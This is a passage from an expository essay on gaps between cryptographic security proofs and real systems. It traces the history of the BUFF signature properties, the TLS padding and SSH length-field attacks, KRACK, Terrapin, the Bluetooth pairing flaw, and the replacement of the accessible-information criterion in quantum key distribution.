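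NIST, the US standards agency, was then choosing signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Cremers and colleagues concluded that only two of the six candidates they examined, Dilithium and Picnic, had all three properties. Falcon guaranteed only message binding. A protocol that was safe with a common version of Ed25519, an existing scheme, could therefore have become vulnerable to ordinary attacks after an upgrade meant to protect it from quantum ones.

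In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes and named the three properties as desirable. At least six of the submissions referred to the BUFF transform.

### A property that no scheme could have

A year later, Don, Fehr and colleagues showed in *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* that practically no scheme can satisfy the 2020 definition of non-resignability. The game behind the definition has two attackers who can't talk to each other. The first picks a message, and the challenger signs it. The second sees the signature but not the message, and has to produce a signature on the same message under a different key. The second attacker also gets a hint, which represents whatever a real attacker might know about the message from context. The hint can be anything that leaves the message hard to guess.

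This restriction doesn't prevent the hint from being a signature on the message under another key. If signatures don't reveal the messages they sign, such a hint is allowed, and the second attacker can submit it. If they do, the second attacker can read the message and sign it. The attacker wins in both cases, and Don and colleagues call their attack "embarrassingly simple in retrospect".

Cremers and colleagues had nevertheless published an argument that the BUFF transform satisfies the definition. To re-sign a message, the attacker needs the hash of the unknown message together with a new public key. Their argument was that nobody can compute this hash without knowing the message. But whoever writes the hint knows the message and can put the hash in the hint. The definition lasted three years, and the faulty claim about hash functions, which came from a 2011 paper by Baecher and others,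 lasted 12.

This flaw is the reverse of the one in the 1984 definition, which accepts schemes that allow a harm. The non-resignability definition excluded every practical scheme, including safe ones. The flaw didn't directly affect real systems, because in practice an attacker doesn't get to write the hint. But NIST had asked designers for a property that, as defined, they couldn't provide, and the conclusion that Dilithium had it rested on the same faulty argument. An impossible definition has one advantage over a definition that is too weak, which is that any proof that a scheme satisfies it must contain a mistake that a careful reader could find.

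The repair took several attempts. Cremers and colleagues revised their definition in 2023 so that the hint could in effect contain no information about the message. Their proof still relied on an assumption that Don and colleagues showed no hash function satisfies. Don and colleagues allowed hints but restricted how the hint-writer computes them. Their version uses a random oracle, an idealised hash function that gives a random answer to each new input and that people can use only by querying it. The hint-writer can't query the oracle, and so can't compute the hash that the attacker needs. They proved that a modified BUFF transform, which adds a random number to each hash, satisfies one form of this definition.

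It remained unclear whether the original transform satisfied any useful definition. *Hide-and-Seek and the Non-Resignability of the BUFF Transform* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) proved that it does, under a new version of the definition in which the attackers even have the signer's secret key. Most of the work went into showing that an attacker who sees the hash of a hidden message can't find the message. The standard results about idealised hash functions don't apply here, because whoever chooses the message may use the hash function to choose it.

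This result also depends on the idealisation. Real hash functions process a long input in steps, each producing an intermediate value. In *Sandwich BUFF*, Fehr, Huang and Kastner (2025) showed that if the hint contains one of these values, the attacker can re-sign the message. The BUFF transform therefore fails the repaired definition once the model includes the steps. They proposed a small change to the transform and proved that it works for the two main designs of hash function, though they still had to idealise the individual steps.

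Research on the other properties has gone more smoothly. Struck and Weishäupl (2025) put the existing properties into a general framework and proved that the BUFF transform achieves every property in it. They also used the framework to identify properties that nobody had defined before, so the list of three was incomplete. Fischlin, Mitrokotsa and Tomy (2025), in *BUFFing Threshold Signature Schemes*, extended the definitions to threshold signatures, which a group of key-holders makes jointly. They found that some versions of exclusive ownership that imply others for ordinary signatures do so for threshold signatures only if the scheme is also robust, which roughly means that dishonest members can't stop the rest from signing.

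### What current standards promise

In 2022 NIST chose Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for standardisation. Falcon's designers said they would add the BUFF transform, which lengthens its longest signatures by 64 bytes to 1,344. Fiedler (2024) told NIST's forum in *BUFF properties for FALCON without increasing the signature size* that the extra bytes are unnecessary. Falcon already hashes the message, and including the public key in that hash is enough to provide the BUFF properties, although the proof uses one of the weaker versions of non-resignability.

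For schemes already in use, standards still describe security mainly in terms of unforgeability. Koblitz and Menezes noted that none of the common signature standards requires the signer to include the public key in the message, a step that would have stopped the standard form of Blake-Wilson and Menezes's attack. *SUF Hybrid Signature* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, divides schemes into those that are only unforgeable, such as RSA and ECDSA, and those that are strongly unforgeable, as the designers of EdDSA and of the standardised forms of Dilithium and SPHINCS+ claim theirs are. Strong unforgeability means that an attacker also can't produce a second signature on a message the signer has already signed. Like the 1984 definition, it concerns a single honestly made key, so it doesn't guarantee that a signature has only one owner.

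## Protocols proved secure in a model that left something out

The automated proofs about ACME and Station-to-Station failed because their rule for checking signatures oversimplified how real signatures work. Cryptographers had also published security proofs for parts of TLS, which secures web traffic; SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers; WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi; and Bluetooth pairing. Those proofs made similar simplifications. Later attacks exploited features of the real systems that the proofs had left out, so they didn't require a mistake in the mathematics.

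### Padding in TLS

Once two computers share a key, they need to keep each message secret and to notice if anyone changes it. To detect changes, the sender attaches a tag, a short check value computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, compared how three protocols combined tags with encryption:

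- SSL and its successor TLS computed the tag, then encrypted the message and tag together.
- IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, encrypted the message, then computed the tag from the ciphertext.
- SSH encrypted the message and sent it with a tag computed from the unencrypted message.

Only IPsec's order is safe with every secure encryption scheme and every secure tag. Krawczyk showed that SSL's order isn't by building an encryption scheme that hides messages perfectly from an eavesdropper but, when used in SSL's order, lets an active attacker discover passwords. He also proved that SSL's order is safe with the kinds of encryption SSL used in practice, including cipher block chaining (CBC), and wrote that current implementations using them were "safe".

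CBC cuts a message into blocks, for example of 16 bytes. Before encrypting a block, the sender combines it bit by bit with the previous ciphertext block, so an attacker who flips a bit in one ciphertext block also flips the same bit in the next block of the decrypted message. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender combines it with a starting value. Messages rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so TLS adds padding at the end, and the last byte gives the padding's length.

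Krawczyk's proof left out the padding. It also assumed a new random starting value for every packet, as Koblitz and Menezes explain, but TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet as its starting value. Attackers eventually exploited both differences.

Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 that a receiver who reveals whether the padding is correct also reveals the message. The attacker flips bits in the block before the one they want to read and sends the result to the receiver. The receiver always rejects it, because the attacker can't produce a valid tag. But the receiver can stop as soon as it finds wrong padding, and it checks the tag only if the padding is right. An attacker who can tell these cases apart can use the bits they flipped to work out the last byte of the message block in at most 256 attempts, one for each possible value of the byte.

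In 2003 Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux applied this to TLS by timing the rejections. Every rejection closed the connection, so they needed a secret that software resends with each connection, such as a password. As in Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on SSL's use of RSA, how the server rejected messages served as a decryption oracle. The time to discovery is one year, or two if you count to the attack on TLS itself.

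Krawczyk had warned that his positive result was fragile, and that even a simple encoding of the message before encryption could break security. Padding is such an encoding. So the 2001 paper gave an assurance about real implementations but also explained well why someone might not want to rely on it.

TLS 1.1 (2006) required a receiver that found bad padding to treat the message as having no padding and check the tag anyway, so that the two kinds of rejection would look alike. This left a small timing difference, because the receiver had slightly more data to process when it removed no padding, but the designers thought the difference was too small to exploit.

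In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a proof about TLS that included the padding. The proof assumed that an attacker couldn't tell why a message failed, and they warned that it might not apply to systems where the attacker could. Two years later Paterson, working with AlFardan, measured the remaining timing difference and used it to recover messages. They wrote that their attacks did not contradict the 2011 results but "relativize their applicability to practice", which Koblitz and Menezes take to mean that the results don't apply to practice.

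Koblitz and Menezes also quote Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, who judged in *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011) that Krawczyk's proof was mathematically correct but his model was inaccurate. The model left out padding, but the 2011 proof shows that TLS can still be proved secure with padding included, as long as all rejections look the same to the attacker. The definition also had a gap, because real attackers could tell one kind of rejection from another.

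The starting values are a simpler case, since the proof described a different protocol. An attacker who knows the next starting value in advance, and can get the victim to encrypt chosen text, can test guesses about earlier messages. In 2011, ten years after Krawczyk's proof, Duong and Rizzo used this weakness in BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0. Wei Dai had described the same weakness in SSH by 2002, so cryptographers had known about it for most of that time.

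TLS 1.3 (2018) dropped CBC and allows only ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in a single algorithm, such as Galois/Counter Mode. The receiver rejects an altered message before checking any padding. Researchers also analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 before its release, some using the Tamarin prover, whereas Krawczyk's proof came two years after TLS 1.0.

TLS 1.3 also removed a conflict with the usual definition of secure key exchange, which requires that an attacker cannot tell the session key from a random one. Older versions of TLS used the session key to encrypt the last messages of the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the key. An attacker given a candidate key could test it on those messages, so the handshake failed the definition, even though the test doesn't help an attacker who hasn't been given a candidate. TLS 1.3 encrypts the handshake with separate keys.

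### The length field in SSH

The first four bytes of an SSH packet give its length, and SSH encrypts them to make it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin and end. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the first block to read the length, then wait for that much data before it checks the authentication tag.

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre analysed this part of SSH in 2002. They showed that the protocol as specified failed a version of the two-message game, and proved that any of several small changes would make it secure against an attacker with a decryption oracle. In their model, the oracle takes a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or a single error symbol. They recognised that decryption can fail in several ways, but the attacker in their model doesn't see which failure occurred. The model also omits the length field.

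Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), used the length field to read parts of messages:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block and sends it to the server again as the first block of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and takes the first 32 bits as the packet's length.
3. The attacker sends more data, one block at a time, until the server reports a bad tag.
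4. The amount of data sent reveals the length. By combining this with two ciphertext blocks that they have already seen, the attacker gets the first 32 bits of the original message block.

This would always work if the server accepted any length, though it would take about 2²⁷ blocks (134 million) on average. But OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH implementations, rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes and lengths that didn't give a whole number of blocks. The length in step 2 is effectively random, so it passes the first check only if its first 14 bits are zero, which happens about once in 16,000 attempts. Passing the second check requires four more bits to have the right values, so the probability of recovering 32 bits is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. An attacker who passes only the first check still learns 14 bits, because OpenSSH closed the connection in a different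 way for each failure.

Every failed attempt ends the connection, but some clients reconnect automatically and send the same password again. Against such a client, an attacker who chooses when to inject each block would need at most 16,400 connections to recover 32 bits. Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on an OpenSSH server they had altered so that about one attempt in four passed the first check, and they reliably recovered 32 bits. On an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The 1 in 262,000 probability therefore comes from a calculation, although the test on the altered server confirmed that the steps after the first check work.

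The attack also applies to one of the variants that the 2002 paper had proved secure, which uses random starting values and random padding. If somebody had added this variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could have won the two-message game every time. Giving the same error for both length checks would not have helped, because the attacker could still see whether the server rejected the packet or waited for more data. Three other variants from 2002 resist the attack, though Albrecht and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove them secure. Paterson and Watson formally analyzed one of these three in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), and described the attacks as having "partially" invalidated the 2002 analysis.

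The flaw became public on 14 November 2008, when CPNI, a British government agency, published the advisory *Plaintext Recovery Attack Against SSH*, so the time to discovery is six years. OpenSSH's developers complained that the advisory gave too little technical detail to assess, but they thought the problem was "substantially similar to a known weakness".

As with TLS, both the description and the definition were incomplete. The description had no length field, and the definition didn't consider an attacker who can send part of a ciphertext and watch how the receiver reacts. Joux, Martinet and Valette had already noticed a similar gap in definitions of encryption, which assume that the attacker submits a whole message at once. A smart card may encrypt a message block by block and return each result immediately, so the attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous result. CBC is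 insecure against such an attacker. But according to Albrecht and colleagues, none of the research that followed considered errors during decryption, so it could not have been used directly to analyse SSH.

### Attempts to define leakage

The attacks on TLS and SSH are side-channel attacks, which use information a device leaks while it works, such as the time an operation takes, the power the device draws, the radiation it gives off or the errors it reports. Koblitz and Menezes write that such attacks have been important since at least the 1940s, but that nobody seriously tried to model them until the 2000s.

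The best-known model is leakage resilience. It gives the attacker some information about the secret key, up to a fixed limit such as half of its bits, and requires the scheme to remain secure. Koblitz and Menezes call the model "woefully inadequate". They object mainly that nobody can guarantee real attacks will stay below the limit, because the amount of leakage depends on how the manufacturer built the device, how close the attacker can get and how the rest of the system works. They also argue that leakage-resilient schemes tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more opportunities and makes practical protections harder to add. They think no formal model can cover side channels and engineers have to deal with them one at a time.

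The objection about the limit seems right, but it doesn't show that leakage resilience is useless. If two schemes were otherwise equal, the one that can safely lose part of its key would be better. The objection about complexity is stronger because the schemes usually aren't otherwise equal. A limit on leaked key bits also wouldn't have covered the attacks on TLS and SSH, in which the key stayed secret and the receiver's reactions revealed the message.

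Dealing with side channels one at a time is difficult because a defense against one attack can make another possible. Suppose a device does extra work whenever a bit of the secret key is 1. Engineers can add dummy steps for the 0 bits, so that timing and power use no longer reveal the key. But an attacker who can cause faults in the device may then find the 0 bits, because a fault during a dummy step doesn't change the output.

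A correct theorem can also lead designers to overlook a side channel. The usual definition of a secure tag gives the attacker an oracle that computes tags. Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin proved that a second oracle, which checks whether a tag is valid, doesn't help the attacker forge one, so a designer might reasonably omit it to keep the definition simple. But a practical attack measures how long a device takes to check a tag, and a designer whose definition leaves out checking has no reason to think of that attack.

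### Two proofs for Wi-Fi and the step between them

A device joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point in what is called the 4-way handshake. The two already share a secret, which on a home network comes from the password. In the first two messages they exchange random numbers, which both use to compute a fresh session key. The last two messages confirm that they have the same key. After receiving message 3, the device installs the key, meaning that it starts encrypting data with it.

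In 2005, He and co-authors proved the handshake secure. Vanhoef's 2017 slides for the Wi-Fi Alliance, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, summarise their guarantee as the secrecy of the negotiated key. The proof also covered authentication, meaning that each side can be sure of the other's identity. WPA2's main encryption protocol had its own security proof. This protocol hides each packet with a mask computed from the session key and a packet number, and it is secure only if no packet number is used twice with the same key.

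Messages sometimes get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if it doesn't receive message 4. The device then installs the same key again, which resets the packet number, so the next packets get the same masks as earlier ones. An attacker can cause this by blocking message 4, and radio interference can cause it by accident. Suppose the attacker knows that a packet contains 0110 and sees that its encrypted form is 1011. The two differ in the first, second and fourth positions, so the mask is 1101, and the attacker can use it to decrypt any other packet with the same number.

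Android 6.0 and later versions, along with many Linux systems, had a worse problem. The Wi-Fi standard suggests erasing the session key from memory after installing it, apparently as a precaution. When message 3 arrived again, these systems installed the erased key, which was now all zeros, so an attacker could read everything they sent. About half of all Android devices were vulnerable to this in October 2017.

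The 2005 theorem is still true. The attacker never learns the session key (except in the all-zero case, where the device stops using it) and can't impersonate either side in the handshake. But the proof's model had no step for installing a key, so the theorem could not guarantee that a device installs each key only once. The encryption protocol needs that guarantee, and its own proof assumes it. Keeping the key secret was a sensible goal for the handshake, but the encryption protocol needed more, and this gap in the definition shows up only when the two are combined.

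Mathy Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017), he recalls being asked at a doctoral defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was secure. It seemed to be, since there had been no attacks in 14 years and there was a proof. Some time later, while checking claims about OpenBSD for another paper, he noticed the line that installs the key. He wondered what would happen if it ran twice, and returned to the question a few weeks later. The attack became public in October 2017, so the time to discovery is 12 years. The proof seems to have made people less inclined to look for flaws, although its theorem didn't cover the step that failed.

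Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, then got around the official fix. Networks also have a group key, which protects messages sent to every device at once. The attacker lets a device install a new group key, then uses a message from the power-saving system to make the device reinstall the old one. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard would help. By 2020 other researchers had built one in Tamarin that included the handshakes, the power-saving messages and the effects of repeating a packet number. The model reproduced the attacks when the researchers left out the fixes. With the fixes included, they proved that the session and group keys stay secret.

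SSH had a similar flaw. In December 2023, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk published Terrapin, an attack that lets someone who controls the network delete packets from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing. Both sides count packets, and each packet's authentication tag depends on the current count. The count begins during the unencrypted handshake and doesn't restart when encryption begins, so an attacker can insert an extra packet before encryption starts and remove one afterwards, and the numbers still match. The deleted packet may be one that would have turned on additional protections.

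Terrapin works against some encryption modes that SSH software adopted long after 2002, so it doesn't contradict the proof by Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre. But anyone who analyses the encrypted part of SSH alone will naturally assume that both sides start with the same count, which the handshake doesn't guarantee.

### Half of a point in Bluetooth

When someone pairs two Bluetooth devices that have screens, both may display a six-digit number and ask the owner to confirm that the numbers match. This check is meant to expose an attacker who intercepts and alters messages between the devices. The standard's goal was to limit such an attacker to one success in a million attempts.

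The devices agree on a key using an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation and can be added together by certain formulas. Each device picks a secret number, multiplies a public starting point by it and sends the result to the other. Each then multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same point, which gives them the key. They compute the six digits from some random numbers and the x-coordinates of the two points they exchanged.

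Lindell's *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009) gave what it called "a rigorous proof" that this method was secure. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Lindell used whole points because he treated the curve as an abstract group, a set of elements that can be combined but have no other features. These elements have no coordinates, so his model couldn't represent a device that checks a point's x-coordinate and ignores its y-coordinate.

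*Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* (Biham and Neumann, 2018) describes an attack that changes the y-coordinate of both points to zero in transit. The six digits still match, because the x-coordinates are the same. The altered points are no longer on the right curve, but the formulas for adding points don't use the constant in the curve's equation that would reveal this. On the curve where an altered point lies, adding the point to itself gives the equivalent of zero. Each device therefore ends up with zero if its secret number is even, and with the altered point if it is odd.

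A quarter of the time both secret numbers are even, so both devices derive their key from zero and the attacker can derive it too. An attacker who keeps intercepting messages can also succeed in some of the other cases. The attacker can tell from the first device's next message whether that device's number was odd, and if it was, guesses whether the other device's number is odd or even. This raises the success rate to 50%, and the pairing fails in the other half of attempts.

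Biham and Neumann tested the attack with a modified USB adapter that made the changes itself, so they didn't have to intercept radio signals between two other devices. They found that the Android software and chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel were all vulnerable. Those three companies made most of the world's Bluetooth chips.

A device can prevent the attack by checking that each point it receives is on the right curve. After a 2008 patent described how invalid points could expose a device's secret number, the standard recommended this check, but only as one of three options. Most manufacturers chose instead to change the secret number regularly. That stops the attack in the patent but not Biham and Neumann's, which needs only one pairing. So specialists knew that invalid points were dangerous before Lindell published his proof, but they took another nine years to find this attack.

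Of the four protocols, Bluetooth is the clearest case of a proof that described the protocol incorrectly. Lindell's definition of security rules out Biham and Neumann's attack, and in the protocol he described, the two screens would almost certainly have shown different numbers. Preventing the attack would have required comparing the proof with the standard line by line, not a better definition.

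*Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* (Fischlin and Sanina, 2021) made such a comparison and found another mismatch. Lindell's proof uses the two exchanged points to tell one pairing from another, but the standard lets a device reuse a point in several pairings. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore can't guarantee even basic correctness for real Bluetooth. A later analysis of Bluetooth 5.0 by Sun and Sun also assumed that the devices use whole points.

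Fischlin and Sanina also describe an attack from 2021 that mixes two ways of pairing. One device displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare, and the other asks the owner to type in a six-digit number. The attacker connects to both and gets the owner to type the first device's number into the second. Earlier proofs didn't cover this attack because they considered each pairing method separately. Because of such attacks, Fischlin and Sanina say that nobody can prove the whole of Bluetooth secure in the usual sense. They proved the weaker result that if no attacker interferes when two devices first pair, their later connections are secure. To get this guarantee in practice, people would also have to turn off Bluetooth's older and weaker modes.

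## A measure of secrecy for quantum keys that failed once the key was used

Like the flaw in WPA2, a flaw in quantum key distribution showed up only when two components were combined. The field's early definition of secrecy allowed keys that stayed secret only until they were used.

Quantum key distribution lets two people, Alice and Bob, produce a shared secret key by sending quantum signals such as single particles of light. In BB84, the protocol that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, Alice encodes each random bit in one of two ways, called bases, chosen at random. Measuring a signal in the basis Alice used gives the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and disturbs the signal. Bob measures each signal in a randomly chosen basis. He and Alice then announce their bases and keep only the bits for which the bases match. They compare a sample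 of these bits and, if too many differ, abort on the assumption that an eavesdropper, Eve, has interfered. Otherwise they correct the remaining errors and compress the bits into a shorter key to remove whatever Eve may have learned.

The security of the key doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, so a proof can cover an Eve with unlimited computing power. But unlike a classical eavesdropper, Eve can let the signals interact with a quantum system of her own, store that system, and decide later how to measure it. The timing matters because one measurement usually destroys what a different one would have revealed.

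### What a measurement can reveal

Dominic Mayers published the first proof against an unlimited Eve in 1996. Portmann and Renner (2014), in *Cryptographic security of quantum key distribution*, describe the criterion that this and other early proofs used. It limits Eve's accessible information, which is the most that any measurement of her system would tell her about the key:

Iacc(S; E) = max I(S; Z)

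Here S is the key, E is Eve's system and Z is the result of a measurement on E. I(S; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about S, and the maximum is over all measurements. A key counted as secure if it was almost uniformly random and Eve's accessible information was close to zero.

This condition looked right because classical cryptographers already used the same one, with Z standing for whatever the eavesdropper knew, and because taking the maximum covers every measurement that physics allows. The classical condition also limits the damage when some of the key leaks. If Eve learns k further bits of data, her information about the key grows by at most k bits. With quantum systems, it can grow by more than k bits, an effect physicists call locking.

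### An eavesdropper who waits

König, Renner and colleagues, in *Locking of accessible information and implications for the security of quantum cryptography*, turned locking into a counterexample. They circulated the paper in December 2005 and published it in 2007. It describes an n-bit key and a quantum system that Eve might hold, made up of about 0.63n qubits (a qubit is the smallest quantum system that can store a bit):

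1. The first n − 1 bits of the key spell out a list of bases, one for each of Eve's qubits. Each entry is one of three possible bases.
2. Each qubit contains a random bit, encoded in the basis that the list gives for it.
3. The last bit of the key is 1 if an odd number of these hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Eve has only three qubits and the hidden bits are 1, 0 and 0, so the last key bit is 1. If she knows the list, she measures each qubit in the right basis, reads all three bits and works out the last key bit. Without the list, she has a 1 in 27 chance of guessing all three bases. If she guesses even one wrong, that qubit gives a random result and her answer is no better than a coin toss.

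Eve could also measure all the qubits together, but König and colleagues proved that no measurement gives her more than e^(−(n−2)/8) bits of information about the key. For a 1,000-bit key, that is less than 10⁻⁵⁴ of a bit, so the key easily meets the old criterion.

Now Alice uses this key to encrypt a 1,000-bit message with a one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with one bit of the key and is perfectly secure if the key is perfect. Suppose Eve already knows the first 999 bits of the message, perhaps because they are a standard header. She compares them with the ciphertext to get the first 999 bits of the key, and with them the list of bases. She then measures her qubits and learns the last key bit with certainty, which gives her the one message bit she didn't know.

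After learning 999 bits, Eve has gone from almost no information to all 1,000. This is one bit more than classical information would allow, and that bit was the only one still protecting anything. Other examples of locking have much larger gaps. *Locking classical information* (2010) describes a key distribution protocol that leaves Eve with very little accessible information about the key, although a tiny amount of further data would unlock it.

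König and colleagues showed that an unsafe key could meet the criterion, so a proof that a protocol met the criterion was not enough to show that its keys were safe to use. They did not attack BB84 or any other real protocol.

### Why a guarantee can fail in a larger system

Portmann and Renner say that the old criterion keeps Eve from guessing the key only "if the key is never used". A definition written for one component usually covers what an attacker can do until that component finishes. In a larger system, other components then use its output, which can give the attacker new information to combine with whatever they saved earlier. The other components may also depend on something the definition didn't guarantee, as Wi-Fi's encryption did.

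Classical cryptographers had met this type of flaw before. In 2000 and 2001 Ran Canetti and, independently, Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner proposed defining security by comparison with an ideal system instead of by what the attacker knows. The cryptographer describes a system that does the job perfectly and requires that nobody can tell the real system from it. The tester who tries to tell them apart plays everything outside the protocol, including the attacker and the programs that supply the protocol's inputs and use its outputs.

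For the one-time pad, the ideal system is a channel that delivers the message and reveals only its length to Eve. In the real system, Eve also sees a ciphertext. But with a perfect key, the ciphertext is a random string of a kind that anyone who knows the length could generate, so Eve learns no more than she would from the ideal channel.

A definition of this kind still holds when the component is used inside a larger system, because any larger system can serve as the tester. If replacing the ideal component with the real one noticeably changed the larger system's behavior, a tester could use that change to tell the two components apart, which the definition rules out.

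### Distance from an ideal key

Two papers applied this idea to quantum keys at the same conference in 2005: Ben-Or, Horodecki and colleagues, in *The Universal Composable Security of Quantum Key Distribution*, and Renner and König, in *Universally Composable Privacy Amplification Against Quantum Adversaries*. The criterion that came out of this work is:

½ ‖ρ(SE) − τ(S) ⊗ ρ(E)‖₁ ≤ ε

The first term, ρ(SE), describes the real key together with Eve's system. The second describes the ideal case, in which the key is perfectly random, τ(S), and independent of Eve's system, ρ(E). The left-hand side is the trace distance between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a measurement can always tell them apart. Someone who receives one of the two at random can identify it with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2.

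The tester gets both the key and Eve's system, so can do what the waiting eavesdropper does. In König and colleagues' example, the tester uses the first n − 1 bits of the key to choose the measurement and compares the result with the last bit. The two always match if the key is real, but only half the time if it is ideal. A tester who says "real" whenever they match is right three times out of four, so the trace distance is at least 1/2. Making the key longer drives the accessible information towards zero but doesn't reduce this distance.

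Nothing that happens to the key or to Eve's system afterwards can increase the trace distance. So if a thief would get into a bank account with probability p when the bank uses an ideal key, the probability with the real key is at most p + ε. The errors of separate keys add up. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and Alice and Bob make a million keys, the total is at most 10⁻⁴. Alice and Bob also need a short shared key to authenticate their public messages, and they may take it from the previous run. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that each run then adds only a fixed amount to the error. This settled an old worry, which they credit to Bennett and John Smolin, that the keys might get worse quickly because every run is slightly imperfect.

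No criterion can guarantee that a key is safe whenever the protocol finishes without aborting, because Eve might happen to measure every signal in the right basis, cause no errors and learn the whole key. The full definition therefore multiplies the distance by the probability that the protocol produces a key. It limits the chance that Alice and Bob accept an insecure key, but does not measure how safe a key is once they have accepted it.

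### Old protocols, new proofs

Theorists in the field found the flaw nine years after Mayers's proof, counting to the 2005 preprint, or 11 years counting to journal publication. They had suspected it for some time. Ben-Or and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2003, describe the limits of the old criterion as "folklore". The replacement was in print before the counterexample, and Renner and König worked on both.

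Ben-Or and colleagues had also proved that the old criterion implies the new one, but only if the accessible information is extremely small compared with the length of the key. For a 1,000-bit key it would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰¹ bits. The counterexample guarantees only 10⁻⁵⁴, so the proof does not cover it. Ben-Or and colleagues had left open whether such a strict condition was necessary, and König and colleagues showed that a condition of this kind is. A protocol can meet it by producing much shorter keys.

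Most protocols didn't need even that. Many early proofs first showed that Alice and Bob could have shared a nearly perfect entangled state, a pair of quantum systems so closely linked that Eve's system can have almost no connection with either. They then used this to show that Eve's accessible information was small. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that the trace-distance criterion follows directly from the same intermediate result, as did König and colleagues, so only the last step of the proof had to change and users of BB84 could keep their protocol. Peter Shor and John Preskill's 2000 proof for BB84 is of this type, and the review *Continuous-variable quantum communication* (2025) gives it as an example of the old approach. Renner and König took another route and proved that the usual way of compressing the bits already produces keys that meet the new criterion.

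The new criterion doesn't help if the model of the equipment is wrong. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proofs that assumed Alice sends single particles of light. Real devices used weak laser pulses, which sometimes contained more than one particle, and an attack published in 1995 exploited the difference.

### What does ε mean?

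Renner and König wrote that if a key meets the criterion, the real and ideal situations "can be considered to be identical with probability at least 1 − ε". Horace Yuen has disputed this reading since 2009, according to his supporter Iwakoshi (2017) in *Yuen's Criticisms on Security of Quantum Key Distribution and Onward*. The reading relies on the result that if two ordinary probability distributions are at distance ε, one can construct a pair of random quantities, one from each, that differ with probability ε. In *On the Foundations of Quantum Key Distribution*, Yuen (2012) replied that this construction is irrelevant because a real key has one distribution, and if that distribution isn't uniform, it doesn't become uniform with probability 1 − ε.

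The dispute reached the press in 2012 after Osamu Hirota made a related argument. An appendix to Hirota's *Incompleteness and Limit of Quantum Key Distribution Theory* (2012) lists news reports that quantum cryptography had a "proven security defect". Renner's *Reply to recent scepticism about the foundations of quantum cryptography* (2012) answered that Hirota and Yuen had mistaken a condition that is sufficient for security for one that is necessary. They wanted every possible value of an n-bit key to have a probability close to 2⁻ⁿ. Renner's example is a million-bit key that is perfect except that whenever it would have been all zeros, it becomes all ones. The all-ones key is then twice as likely as it should be, which breaks their condition. But the change happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it makes no practical difference.

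Yuen said that Renner had misrepresented the criticism, which also concerned the numerical values of ε. Renner had said that ε = 10⁻²⁰ was achievable for a million-bit key and sufficient for all practical purposes. Yuen answered that Eve might then guess the entire key with probability 10⁻²⁰, so the key might be no harder to guess than a perfect 66-bit key. Yuen also said that the best available analysis reached only 10⁻¹⁴, and only for a one-bit key. Yuen (2016) added in *Security of Quantum Key Distribution* that even 10⁻²⁰ is inadequate for a system that uses a vast number of keys.

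Yuen has a point about the wording. Ferradini and colleagues, who include Renner, acknowledge that the result about ordinary distributions doesn't directly apply to quantum states. They start instead from three conditions that any "probability of being different" should meet, and show that the largest measure meeting them lies between one and two times the trace distance. They therefore require twice the trace distance to be at most ε, and interpret ε as the maximum probability of failure.

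Whatever one calls ε, using the real key instead of an ideal one raises the probability of any bad event by no more than the trace distance, and that is the guarantee that matters to users. It also weakens the comparison with a 66-bit key. Someone with enough computing power can find a 66-bit key by trying every possibility, whereas more guesses against the million-bit key barely raise the chance of success above 10⁻²⁰. How small ε should be still depends on how many keys people use and how much harm a failure would do. Renner's figure looks optimistic for practice, since Ferradini and colleagues give about 10⁻¹⁰ as a typical value.

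The trace-distance criterion is still the standard one. *Security proofs for practical QKD*, a 2025 review, reports that most current proofs use it. *Finite-key security of BB84 with passive receivers via reduction to active measurements*, a proof from November 2026, uses it for a version of Bennett and Brassard's 1984 protocol.

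## Homomorphic encryption and results that reveal the key

The accessible-information criterion worked for classical keys but failed when theorists applied it to quantum ones. Homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on data without decrypting it, had a similar problem. Designers of these schemes defined security with IND-CPA, Goldwasser and Micali's two-message game in which the attacker has no decryption oracle. This definition was adequate until 2017, when a new kind of scheme appeared that gave slightly wrong answers.

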